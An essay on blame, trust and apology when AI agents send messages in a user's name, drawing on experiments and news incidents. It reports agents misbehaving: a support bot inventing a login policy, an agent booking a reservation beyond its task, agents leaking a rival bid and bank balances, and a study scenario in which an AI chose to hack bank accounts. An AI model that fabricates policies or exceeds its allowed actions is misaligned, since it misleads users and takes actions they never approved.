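In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) explored how people feel about software that goes further and imitates a particular person. They interviewed 32 users of Facebook, LinkedIn and X about eight imagined "clones", each built from a user's own data. One clone would keep up a friendship by liking and commenting on the friend's posts, and another would make up messages to turn down unwelcome invitations. The researchers also built chatbots that imitated six of the participants, and three friends of each participant chatted with that person's chatbot.

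The interviewees saw some convenience and comfort in clones, but also thought they threatened the user's authenticity and gave everyone online a reason to be more sceptical. Users also tended to act more like their clones so that friends wouldn't notice a difference. A user whose agent is wittier or more attentive than they are could therefore end up imitating it in person.

These were reactions to sketches and demonstrations, and the friends knew they were talking to a clone, so the interviews can't show how much trust someone loses after unknowingly chatting with one for months.

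### Customers who thought they were writing to a person

A business can also impersonate a person by giving its software a human name. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, kept getting logged out when they switched devices. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reported that an AI system had written the email and made up the policy.

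According to eWeek, Sam described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Users believed this, complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and in some cases reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy.

It is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the AI. Many programmers work on several machines, so a real limit of one device would also have driven customers away. But some complained about the lack of transparency, and a critic on Hacker News objected to the AI's human name. For them, the mistake called into question Cursor's integrity as well as its ability.

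Truell later apologised on Hacker News. He said that a change meant to make logins more secure had caused the problem and that the user had received a refund. Cursor continued to use AI for the first reply to support emails, but began to label those replies clearly.

Labelling messages as AI-written can also drive customers away. TechSpot's *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI* reports that more than 70% of holiday rental managers now use AI in some form, and quotes a guest who became uncomfortable and cancelled a booking after the host disclosed it. The host's first message had mentioned that AI would write to guests, and had reserved the right to correct anything it told them. The guest asked which messages came from the AI before cancelling. This is a single Reddit post, and the guest may have objected as much to the host's right to correct the AI as to the AI itself, since the guest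 could not rely on anything the AI promised, such as a late check-in.

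## Does the recipient blame the user or the agent?

The Airbnb host who reserved the right to correct whatever the AI told guests was trying to use an AI without answering for its mistakes. Ana hopes for something similar when she tells Ben that her agent sent the rebuke. Whether she gets it depends partly on whether he blames her or the agent.

Blame and trust are separate judgements. Ben blames Ana if he thinks she did something wrong and should answer for it, while his trust in her is a matter of what he is willing to risk on her from now on. If a hacker had sent the message from Ana's account, he wouldn't blame her, but he might be wary of her emails for a while. If she forgot to attach a file, he would blame her for that but trust her as much as before.

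In this case Ben could accept that Ana meant him no harm, which would restore his trust in her benevolence, and still think she was careless to let an agent send messages she hadn't read. That carelessness would count against her ability, and could also count against her integrity if he thinks a considerate colleague wouldn't risk other people's feelings that way.

### What Ana did herself

Ana didn't write the message, but Ben could blame her for four things she did or failed to do:

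- Her instruction: she asked the agent to follow up on the project without mentioning that the client had caused the delay.
- The permission: she let the agent send messages from her work account without asking her first.
- The missing check: she went into her meeting without looking at what the agent was going to send.
- The slow response: nobody corrected the message until the meeting was over.

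The permission matters most because it applies to every message the agent sends. It is also easy to give without thinking. People may blame a user less for misunderstanding a setting, as Matt Robb did with "always allow", than for knowingly taking the risk. A slow response looks worse if the user never checked the sent folder than if they were in a meeting for an hour.

### Who chose the harmful method

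Experiments on blame and AI rarely separate these faults, but they show that the instruction matters a great deal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The AI did it by hacking into bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78.4 points of blame and the user 45, even though the user had asked for nothing wrong.

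A second experiment varied how much the user had decided.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Users received more of the blame when they specified the harmful method. But they were blamed no less when the AI had chosen the goal as well as the method. If the same holds for messages, Ben, the recipient, would probably blame Ana, the user, far more if she had typed "tell Ben he missed the deadline" than if she had typed "follow up on the project" and the agent had chosen to mention the deadline. Users might be blamed no less when an agent writes to someone unprompted than when it botches a request.

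The comparison isn't quite fair to a user who gives detailed instructions. Someone who orders a bank hack means to do harm, but Ana might have told the agent to rebuke Ben because she thought the delay was his fault. A vague instruction isn't always innocent either. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. They cheated most when they only had to give it a goal, and more than 80% of them did so in that case. A vague goal lets people get the result they want without asking for anything dishonest, so even if Ana only asked the agent to follow up, she may not have wanted a gentle message.

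Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. That person got about 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. If a human assistant had sent the rebuke, Ben would probably blame the assistant more than he blames the agent. The experiments don't show whether he would then blame Ana less, because no version had one person instruct another.

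People also blamed users less when there were more parties to blame. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although that user had done the same thing. Participants rated each party separately, so the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. There was no such drop for a user who had ordered the hacking.

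Ben might therefore blame Ana less if he thinks a series of programs produced the message than if he thinks "Ana's agent" did. That would be a poor reason to excuse her, because her own part is the same either way.

Another version of the story is closer to what Ana did, because the user gave the AI the instruction and then left it unsupervised. However, this version also added a company that had released the AI without testing its security. Ratings of the user fell overall. Because both changes were made at once, it is impossible to tell how much blame the lack of supervision drew on its own.

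### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* seems to point the other way. Greg Nyilasy and three colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 participants, who read about a two-person bank team that had made a mistake with loans. The team was either an employee and an AI system or two employees. Participants divided the responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100. They gave the human 7 to 14 more points when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

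In the case most like a bad email, the team had put the wrong file numbers on loan applications, and another team had to work overtime to sort them out. Participants gave the employee 65 points of responsibility when the partner was an AI and 54 when it was a colleague. The results were similar when the team had falsified clients' financial information. Even participants who imagined being the employee took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, though they had no evidence that the mistake was theirs.

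Nyilasy and colleagues did not publicly register their predictions and analyses in advance. All four of their studies used hypothetical stories about bank lending, where people may expect a human to make the final decision. The AI was also a partner in a formal process, and people may react differently to an assistant that handles someone's inbox.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free someone seems to be to decide what they do. Participants saw the employee as freer than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility in the study that measured autonomy. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. In another study, how much of a mind participants thought the AI had did not explain the effect.

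Perceived autonomy might also reconcile the two papers. Carro and Lagnado told their participants that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts. The bank stories left open who had made the mistake, and participants tended to assume that the human had been in charge. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect could reverse if the AI had broad delegated authority, and an agent allowed to send emails the user hasn't read has a good deal of such authority.

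The size of the disagreement is easier to see on a common scale. In the first hacking experiment, the user's share of the combined blame was:

45 ÷ (45 + 78.4) ≈ 36%

In the filing error, the employee with an AI partner got 65%. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since one paper asked about blame and the other about responsibility. But the gap is large enough to suggest Ben's view of Ana depends heavily on what he knows. He is likely to assume she was in charge if he has only heard that she uses an agent for her email, but he has much more reason to blame the agent if he knows it picked him out and chose the accusation. Researchers could test this by giving people first one account and then the other of the same message, but neither paper did.

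People seem to lean towards holding the user responsible for ordinary mistakes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 people in the United States to rank the user, the AI's developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms. In one scenario, a business used an AI assistant to help write a routine report for a customer and sent it without noticing small mistakes. Across the six scenarios in the first survey, the average rank was about 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer or deployer and 2.2 for the AI, where 1 meant most responsible. These averages are close, and in one of the scenarios the user deliberately spread false information, so they are only a rough guide to how people would judge a careless email.

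### Does delegating reduce the punishment?

Rating blame is free, but economists have tested whether people also punish someone less for letting another person do the damage when punishing costs money. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. One player could split 20 points equally, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for that player and a partner and 1 each for the other two. The player could also leave the choice to the partner. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

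Players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When players delegated and their partner chose the unfair split, the player lost 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Delegating reduced the player's punishment by about 70%. Players seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% when it wasn't.

Delegators lost almost nothing if the partner chose the fair split. People hardly minded the delegation and held it against a player only when the result was bad. Ana's colleagues may similarly have no complaint about her agent until it insults one of them, even though she takes the same risk with every message.

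An AI agent has little in common with a partner who profits from an unfair choice and can lose money for it, but Bartling and Fischbacher also let some players delegate to a computerised die. When the die selected the unfair split, those players lost 2.98 points to punishment, only about a third less than the 4.64 lost by players who chose that split directly.

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility to explain whom people punished. It defines each player's responsibility as their share of the total increase in the probability of the bad outcome, and assigns none to chance. As a rough example, suppose Ben would have put the probability of such a message at 1% before Ana set up the agent, and at 4% once she let it send emails she hadn't read. The agent then raised the probability from 4% to 100% by sending the message.

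Ana's share: (4 − 1) ÷ (100 − 1) ≈ 3%

The agent's share: (100 − 4) ÷ (100 − 1) ≈ 97%

But if Ben thinks an agent is no more capable of responsibility than a die, its step doesn't count and Ana bears 100% of the blame. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much Ana's share depends on whether Ben thinks the agent can be responsible for what it does.

Other experiments suggest that a go-between can attract blame even with little control over the outcome. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) found that onlookers punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer player when an intermediary, even a completely passive one, stood between them. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013), delegating reduced punishment even though the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Coffman also found that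 people rewarded charitable giving less when an intermediary was more noticeable, much as readers give less credit for a kind message when AI helped write it.

Ana can't expect this protection if Ben thinks she decided to rebuke him and only had the agent deliver the message. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame?*, ran a similar game with students in Spain, in which the decision-maker always chose the split but a spokesperson sometimes announced it. When recipients could punish the two separately, 45% punished someone for an unfair split if the decision-maker announced it, and 66% did if the spokesperson announced it. The wording appears to explain the rise, because spokespeople were more likely to express regret and recipients seem to have taken this as an attempt to dodge blame. When the wording was the same, who delivered the message made no significant difference. As punishment,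 recipients took an average of €1.58 from the decision-maker and €1.14 from the spokesperson, even though the spokesperson had no say in the split.

Participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment were more lenient toward people who had relied on a machine that failed. The fault they judged was closer to the one in Ana's case, because the delegate made mistakes on puzzles rather than selfish choices. That may be why delegating to a person brought no leniency there but a lot in Zurich, since people can more readily blame a partner for taking the money than for getting a puzzle wrong. It is less clear why a machine's mistakes brought any leniency. Feier and colleagues call their experiment exploratory, and they compared delegating with doing the work oneself, without directly testing whether a machine protected people better than a human delegate.

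Even if Ben blames the agent, he can't do much about it. Feier and colleagues discuss what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but a machine isn't a suitable target. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers, who had no connection with her death. Ben could similarly take out his annoyance on Ana because, unlike the agent, she can feel it.

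People don't always treat someone differently when they hold that person more responsible. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants thought selfish people were more responsible if they had followed advice from an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them any differently. Similarly, a recipient might tell a researcher that the user was largely at fault but go on treating the user as before.

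### A company and its chatbot

When the user is a business, a dissatisfied customer can ask a court to decide who is responsible for what the AI did. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known example. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

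Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the website against another.

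The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It was deciding who should pay, not how much a customer blames the company or will trust it again. But it found Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, regardless of whether anyone at the airline meant to mislead Moffatt or even knew what the chatbot wrote.

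### What Ben could reasonably hold against Ana

Reasonable care is a fair standard for Ana too, even though her email won't come before a tribunal. By that standard, Ben has little reason to blame her for the contempt in the message, since the contempt wasn't hers. There was little wrong with her instruction either. A colleague asked to follow up on a project would normally find out what had happened before accusing anyone, and she may have expected the agent to do the same.

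The recipient has a better complaint about Ana's decision to let the agent write to her colleagues. She couldn't have foreseen this particular message, but she could have foreseen that the agent would eventually get something wrong and that her colleagues would think she had done it. How careless she was depends on her experience with the agent. Her confidence was understandable if it had already sent hundreds of sensible emails, but not if it had embarrassed her before.

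Ana's failure to check the message is part of the same complaint. She could have read its two sentences in a few seconds, and a poorly chosen word about a missed deadline can hurt. In her defence, an agent saves much less time if its user has to read everything it writes. But Ana is the one who saves time, and Ben bears some of the risk without having agreed to it.

Ben could test his own reaction by imagining that Ana had let a new human assistant write to colleagues in her name without reading the emails. He would probably think that she should have supervised the assistant at first, but he would not conclude that she despised him. The same reaction seems about right for the agent. Ben would have some reason to doubt how Ana manages her correspondence, but not her professional skill or her regard for him.

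Ana is hardly to blame for the delay if she wrote to Ben as soon as she left the meeting. What she does next matters more, because she now knows what the agent can do. If she leaves its permission unchanged and it insults another colleague next month, Ben would have good reason to blame her almost as much as if she had written the message herself.

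## What kind of apology repairs the damage?

In November 2025 Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, got an email from a startup founder who wanted Zoho to buy the business. The email named a rival bidder and the price it had offered. Vembu then got a second email from the startup founder's "browser AI agent", apologising for disclosing confidential information and adding that "it was my fault as the AI agent".

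*"It was my fault" AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho's Vembu*, a news agency report in The Week, is based only on Vembu's X post about the exchange. It does not include the founder's account, so it is unclear whether the founder asked for the apology or even saw it.

If Vembu believed the apology, he had less reason to think the founder gives away secrets on purpose, but he still knew the price. He could also reasonably wonder whether the agent would pass Zoho's own offer to the next bidder, and the apology gave him no reassurance about that. The report mentions no apology to the rival bidder, which had the most to complain about.

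Some people who read Vembu's post doubted that the leak was an accident. Revealing a competing offer is a risky but familiar way to push up a price. One commenter thought a human was behind the agent and wanted the leak to look like a mistake. The apology can't show whether the leak was accidental, because a founder who staged it could have sent the same apology just as easily.

### Why cost makes an apology believable

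Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*, built a model of this problem. They assume that a person who did harm by accident wants to keep the relationship, while a person who did it on purpose wants only what the offence brought them. Both can say "I'm sorry". An apology distinguishes them only if it costs more than the exploiter would pay and less than the relationship is worth to the sincere person:

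gain from the offence < cost of the apology < value of one future dealing × expected number of future dealings

If each dealing between the two people has a probability *w* of being followed by another, the expected number of future dealings is *w* ÷ (1 − *w*).

Suppose Ana saved ten minutes by letting her agent send Ben a message she hadn't read. Each future dealing with Ben is worth five minutes to her, and after each one there is a 90% chance of another. She can expect 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 more dealings, worth 45 minutes. An apology that takes her half an hour would make sense if she values working with Ben, but not if she only wanted to save ten minutes. An apology from her agent takes her no time, so Ben can't tell from it which is true. The figures are invented, but they show that an apology needn't take much of the user's time when the user gained little from the offence.

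Ohtsubo and Watanabe ran three experiments to test whether costly apologies seem more sincere. In the first, participants imagined an apology that came with a gift. In the second, the apologiser accepted some inconvenience, such as cancelling a part-time job to apologise sooner. In the third, a fictitious partner gave the participant only 200 of 1,000 yen and then apologised, and some participants learned that the partner had paid a fee to send the message. The costly apologies seemed more sincere in all three experiments, and in the third they also made participants less inclined to send a complaint. The fee and the cancelled work gave the victim nothing, so people were responding to the cost itself and not just to receiving a gift.

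The effort put into an apology affects forgiveness less than it affects how sincere the apology seems. Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) asked 790 Japanese workers to imagine, for example, that a friend's stream of texts had got them into trouble with their boss. The friend either travelled more than two hours that night to apologise or apologised the next time they met. When the friend hadn't known they were at work, the effort of the apology had a correlation of 0.47 with its perceived sincerity but only 0.21 with forgiveness. The gap was in the same direction but smaller when the friend had known. So Ben could accept that Ana is sorry and still not quite forgive her.

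Bare apologies, which offer only words, sometimes work too. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* describes an experiment in which a research assistant's errors made participants do badly on a task. They felt better and treated the assistant less aggressively if the assistant apologised, even in private, where the apology could not improve their evaluation. In the trust game described earlier, by contrast, a bare apology had no significant effect. Ohtsubo and Watanabe suggest that the results of such games may depend on what players stand to gain by cooperating again. A colleague who needs Ana's help next week may accept a bare apology for that reason, without being convinced by it.

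*Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value* (Forster, Billingsley and colleagues, 2021) supports the idea that apologies lead to forgiveness partly by showing that the offender values the relationship. Ana's agent has no relationship with Ben to value, and its apology is not evidence that Ana values her relationship with him.

### Six components

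An apology also has to deal with what happened. Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, tested six components in two studies, with 333 and 422 participants:

- **Regret**: saying sorry for the harm.
- **Explanation**: describing what went wrong.
- **Responsibility**: admitting fault.
- **Repentance**: promising not to do it again.
- **Repair**: offering to put things right.
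- **Request for forgiveness**: asking the other person to forgive.

Participants judged apologies with one component or several, and those with more components seemed more effective. Admitting responsibility mattered most, followed by offering repair. Regret, explanation and repentance came next and were about equally important. Asking for forgiveness mattered least.

Ana's first message to Ben, "I didn't write that. My AI agent sent it before I'd seen it", contains only an explanation. The Zoho apology expressed regret and admitted fault, but the fault was the agent's, and an agent loses nothing by admitting fault. The apology also included no offer of repair.

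Lewicki and colleagues also found that apologies seemed more effective after failures of competence than after failures of integrity, which matters for a user who wants to blame an agent.

### "My agent did it"

If responsibility is the most important component, blaming the agent looks like a mistake. Whether it is depends on what the recipient suspects.

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of a job interview with an accountant. The recruiter said her previous employer had reported her for filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version she had done this because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in the other she had done it deliberately. She either took responsibility, apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

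A separate group of 71 students rated her just before and just after hearing the accusation, but before she responded. The table shows how likely people were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Before it | After it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| She did it deliberately | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

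Denial worked much better than apology when she was accused of dishonesty. Apology did slightly better when she was accused of ignorance, although the difference in hiring could be due to chance. The difference between the two responses was clearer in the students' ratings of her integrity. When she was accused of not knowing the rules, the ratings averaged 5.32 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial. When she was accused of cheating, they averaged 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial.

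Kim and colleagues explain this by diagnosticity, or how strongly an admission counts as evidence against a person. A promise to do better can outweigh an admitted mistake, but not admitted dishonesty, which is much stronger evidence.

Neither response fully restored trust. The students also had no history with the accountant, whereas Ben has known Ana for two years. Kim and colleagues mention one earlier experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better than denial after a short series of dealings, but less well after a longer series.

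Ana can't offer a flat denial, since the message came from her account. Her excuse is closer to the one in *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006), in which 189 students watched the accountant apologise and either take all the blame or put some of it on outside causes. Taking all the blame repaired trust better when the accountant's supposed fault was incompetence, but partly blaming outside causes worked better when it was dishonesty, even though that is when people are least likely to believe such an excuse.

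*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* qualifies this advice. Its experiment with 368 people compared an organisation's apology for an ethical failure with an excuse and with a refusal to answer for it. The apology helped trust because people found it more credible, but it also had a drawback that the other two responses avoided. An excuse therefore isn't always the better choice after a failure of integrity, particularly if it sounds far-fetched.

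In *Apology, Restitution, and Forgiveness After Psychological Contract Breach*, DiFonzo, Alongi and Wiele (2020) ran three experiments in which participants read about an organisation that broke a promise of financial aid. An apology and restitution (making good the loss) each made forgiveness more likely, but restitution had the larger effect. Adding restitution to an apology made the apology more effective. When a third party was to blame, however, participants' feelings towards the organisation turned from negative to positive, and restitution was no longer necessary.

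A user can't easily blame an AI agent as a third party, because the user chose it, connected it to the account and gave it permission to send messages. A customer who hears "our chatbot got it wrong" may reject the excuse, as the tribunal did when Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot.

### The danger of a false excuse

A guilty person could take Kim and colleagues' 2004 results as a reason to lie, but a second experiment tested what happens when the truth comes out. In it, 444 students saw the same interview and then read an official finding that the accountant was guilty or innocent.

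When the job candidate was guilty of deliberately falsifying the return, students rated her integrity about equally low whether she had confessed (2.63) or denied it (2.72). Kim and colleagues worry that people punish such liars too little, but the students were less willing to hire her if she had denied it, with an average rating of 2.82 compared with 4.07 if she had confessed.

Users of AI agents tell the equivalent lie when they blame the agent for a message they wrote or approved. It may work at first, because the recipient can rarely check. But a colleague who later sees the instruction "tell Ben he missed the deadline" would resent the lie as well as the insult. Even a true excuse can look like a lie if the details keep changing, as they did with Shane Mac's Slack leak.

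### Matching the apology to the message

**A mistaken message** is usually a failure of competence, so the user should take the blame. When Muse suggested that Matt Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, Robb could have told the buyer, "I didn't set this up properly." Selling at the lower price would have been restitution and also a costly signal, because a seller who was being dishonest about his price would be unlikely to give up $100 to prove otherwise. The user should take the blame for most misdirected messages too.

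**A rude message** calls for Ana to accept only part of the blame. Kim and colleagues didn't test failures of benevolence, but rudeness resembles dishonesty in that one bad act can count heavily against a person. If Ana takes all the blame for the accusation, she in effect says she meant it, which is damaging and untrue. She should say that the agent chose the words and that she doesn't agree with them. But she was careless to let it write to colleagues unchecked, and the findings on competence suggest she should take the blame for that. Admitting it may also make her excuse more believable, because someone who only wanted to escape blame would probably not have mentioned it.

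**A message that passes for the user's own words** is harder to apologise for, and the right apology depends on what the user knew. Robb didn't know that "Yep, I'm here!" was going out from his account, so he could truthfully say that he hadn't lied to the man outside his house. He could then take the blame for the permission he had given.

Suppose instead that Ana had set up her agent to send Ben condolences when his mother died. She would have chosen the deception herself and could blame no one else. An apology would confirm her failure of integrity, but once Ben had found out, denying it would only add a lie. The guilty accountant in Kim and colleagues' study did better by confessing. Restitution would also be different here, because Ben had missed out on Ana's own attention. She could read his long reply about his mother's last weeks and then talk to him about it, if he still wanted to.

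### Customers and coupons

When the user is a business, restitution can be money. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) compared money with words in a 2017 field experiment on about 1.5 million Uber riders. An earlier analysis found that after a very late trip, riders spent 5–10% less with Uber than similar riders whose trips were on time.

In the experiment, a trip counted as late if it was among roughly the latest 5% in its city, generally 10 to 15 minutes over the estimate. An hour after a late trip, riders got one of three apologies or none, with or without a $5 coupon. In one apology, Uber only expressed regret for the delay. In another, it admitted that its estimate was wrong and said "that's our fault", and in the third it promised that it was working on more reliable arrival times. None of the three texts that Halperin and colleagues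 reproduce contains the word "sorry". The researchers then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

The coupon raised spending more than the apology did. After adjustment for differences between riders, the coupon alone raised spending over the next week by about 1.5%, net of its cost to Uber. Adding a plain apology to the coupon did not increase that effect. None of the apologies sent without a coupon had a clear effect that week. Riders who got only the promise spent about 1.6% less over eight weeks than riders who got no email, though the evidence for that difference is borderline.

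These effects are small. In the unadjusted figures, riders spent an average of $45.42 in the following week if they got nothing, $45.74 with a coupon, $45.75 with an apology and $45.65 with both. Recipients opened only about 30% of the emails, which may also explain why the wording made so little difference.

Halperin and colleagues also compared these coupons with $5 coupons that Uber had sent at random times. The random ones did worse, which could mean that customers value money more when it makes up for something. But riders could use a random coupon several times within a week, which would also reduce what they paid, so the two kinds of coupon aren't directly comparable.

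Repeated apologies backfired. The first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2%. After a second late trip, another apology made no significant difference. After a third late trip, riders who got a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who had got only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think an apology acts as a promise of better service, so each new failure breaks it. A business whose agent keeps sending wrong answers can't solve the problem by automatically sending an apology and a voucher after each one.

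Three of the four researchers worked for Uber during the study, although their contract let them publish without Uber's review. A separate experiment at Via, another ride company, also found that a coupon helped after a bad ride and that words alone did not. But an experiment on an auction website found that apologies worked better than money. The seller had offered the money in return for a better rating, so customers may have seen it as a bribe. A user who offers compensation should therefore avoid tying it to the recipient's silence or a good review.

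Uber's riders had no personal relationship with the company, and a late car is not an insult. Ben would probably find a $5 coupon from Ana absurd. To repair the damage with him, Ana would have to correct the record of who caused the delay.

### May an AI write the apology?

A user can also have the AI agent write the apology. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, tested an early version of this, when the main concern was workplace tools such as machine translation. In three scenario studies about a conflict at work, people found an apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive if the sender had used AI tools. Disclosing the tools did not help the sender.

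However, senders who chose to use only one of three available tools faced no penalty. Glikson and Asscher think limited use keeps the final wording close to what the person meant. So someone apologising in a second language could probably have an AI translate a sentence without much harm, as long as the apology was their own.

*How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (2025) studied apologies from companies in a crisis. Its 464 participants read an apology in either a warm or a competent tone. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a person had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants who thought an AI had written the apology found it less sincere and felt more negative emotions than those who thought a person had. A warm tone reduced this disadvantage but also made human apologies more effective, so it gives companies no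 reason to prefer AI-written apologies.

These results fit with the earlier finding that people learned nothing about John's warmth from his apology when it carried an AI label. They also fit the costly-signal model, because a one-click apology takes almost no effort. Ben already knows that Ana has an agent, so he would have good reason to wonder whether it also wrote the apology, which would repeat the original offence.

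An apology that seems insincere may be no better than none. In *Sincerity of apologies*, Grunenberg, Esch and colleagues (2026) asked 604 employees in Germany to imagine competing with a colleague for a promotion. In one version the colleague was helpful, and in the others the colleague sabotaged their work and either apologised or didn't. Participants rated their goodwill towards the colleague, their wish for revenge and their wish to avoid the colleague, each from 1 to 11.

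| What happened | Goodwill | Revenge | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 6.69 | 2.63 | 3.83 |
| Sabotage, no apology | 5.50 | 4.24 | 7.10 |
| Sabotage, apology seemed insincere | 4.71 | 4.08 | 7.72 |
| Sabotage, apology seemed sincere | 7.56 | 2.87 | 5.12 |

People who found the apology insincere felt no better about the colleague than people who got no apology. Those who found it sincere felt as much goodwill as people whose colleague had done nothing wrong, but still wanted more distance.

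Everyone in the two apology rows read the same apology, and Grunenberg and colleagues sorted these readers into two groups of 56 by how sincere they thought it was. Forgiving people may be readier to believe an apology, so the table can't prove that making an apology sound more sincere would produce the whole difference. Sabotage is also much worse than anything Ana did.

### Ana's apology

Ana writes the apology herself and goes to Ben's desk to say it, which takes more trouble than an email and lets him answer.

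| What Ana says | Component |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry about the message you got from my account. It was rude, and it blamed you for something you didn't do." | Regret |
| "I'd let my AI agent email people without showing me first. That was my decision, and it was careless." | Responsibility |
| "It saw your name next to the deadline in the project plan and assumed the delay was yours. I never thought that. I know the client was late." | Explanation |
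| "I've corrected the plan to show when the client's material arrived. If you've already had to explain yourself to anyone, I'll talk to them." | Repair |
| "I've changed the settings, so it can't send anything from my account until I've read it." | Repentance |

She admits her own part before she explains the agent's, so the explanation sounds less like an excuse. She blames the agent only for the accusation and the tone, and says outright that she doesn't share its view. The repair takes some of her time and perhaps an awkward conversation with their manager. Because her promise is about a setting she has already changed, she can keep it more reliably than a promise that the agent will never make another mistake.

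Ana doesn't ask Ben for forgiveness, so he can take as long as he likes to decide whether to forgive. The request for forgiveness was the least valued of the six components of an apology, and Grunenberg and colleagues point out that people can feel pressured to accept an apology and still resent the offence.

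## What can the agent and its user do before a message goes out?

Ana has changed her settings so that her agent can't send anything until she has read it. Her approval is one of several points at which she, the agent or another program can stop a bad message. Limits on the agent's access and checks on who will get the message and what it reveals come before her review. After she approves, a delay can give her time to cancel, and the message can include a note that an agent wrote it.

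### Letting the agent read but not send

A user can stop an agent from sending bad messages by giving it read-only access to an email account, or by having it write drafts that the user sends. Either way, no message with any of the four kinds of failure reaches anyone before the user has read it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes this choice for email. Miriam Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, argues in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026) that permission to read an inbox should never become permission to send without the user's approval.

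The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes working with such a limit in *Blame My AI Agent*. Several agents sort Siegler's incoming email and flag what needs an answer, but Siegler writes every reply, partly to know what goes out in Siegler's name. The agents also offer drafts, which Siegler finds tedious to review and always turns down.

An agent can offend people even if it writes no messages. Siegler now relies on agents to judge which emails need a reply, and jokes that anyone still waiting for one should blame the agent. A friend who gets no answer may feel as slighted as one who gets a curt answer.

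Read-only access to an account also doesn't guarantee that its contents stay private. Shane Mac had given his "Personal CFO" agent read-only access to his bank accounts, according to Mint. That setting could stop the agent from moving his money, but his balances still ended up on the company Slack, where his other agent could post. A user therefore has to consider what all the connected agents and accounts make possible together.

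Some permissions are too broad for the task. Vogel cites a Forbes report that the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. Limits can also loosen over time because letting an agent send messages is convenient. Since August 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude have been able to let it send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without approving each one, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026).

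### The rules that developers publish

Once an agent can send messages, its behaviour depends a good deal on how its developer has trained the underlying model. OpenAI publishes its aims for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The company added principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and reorganised the whole document on 29 October 2026.

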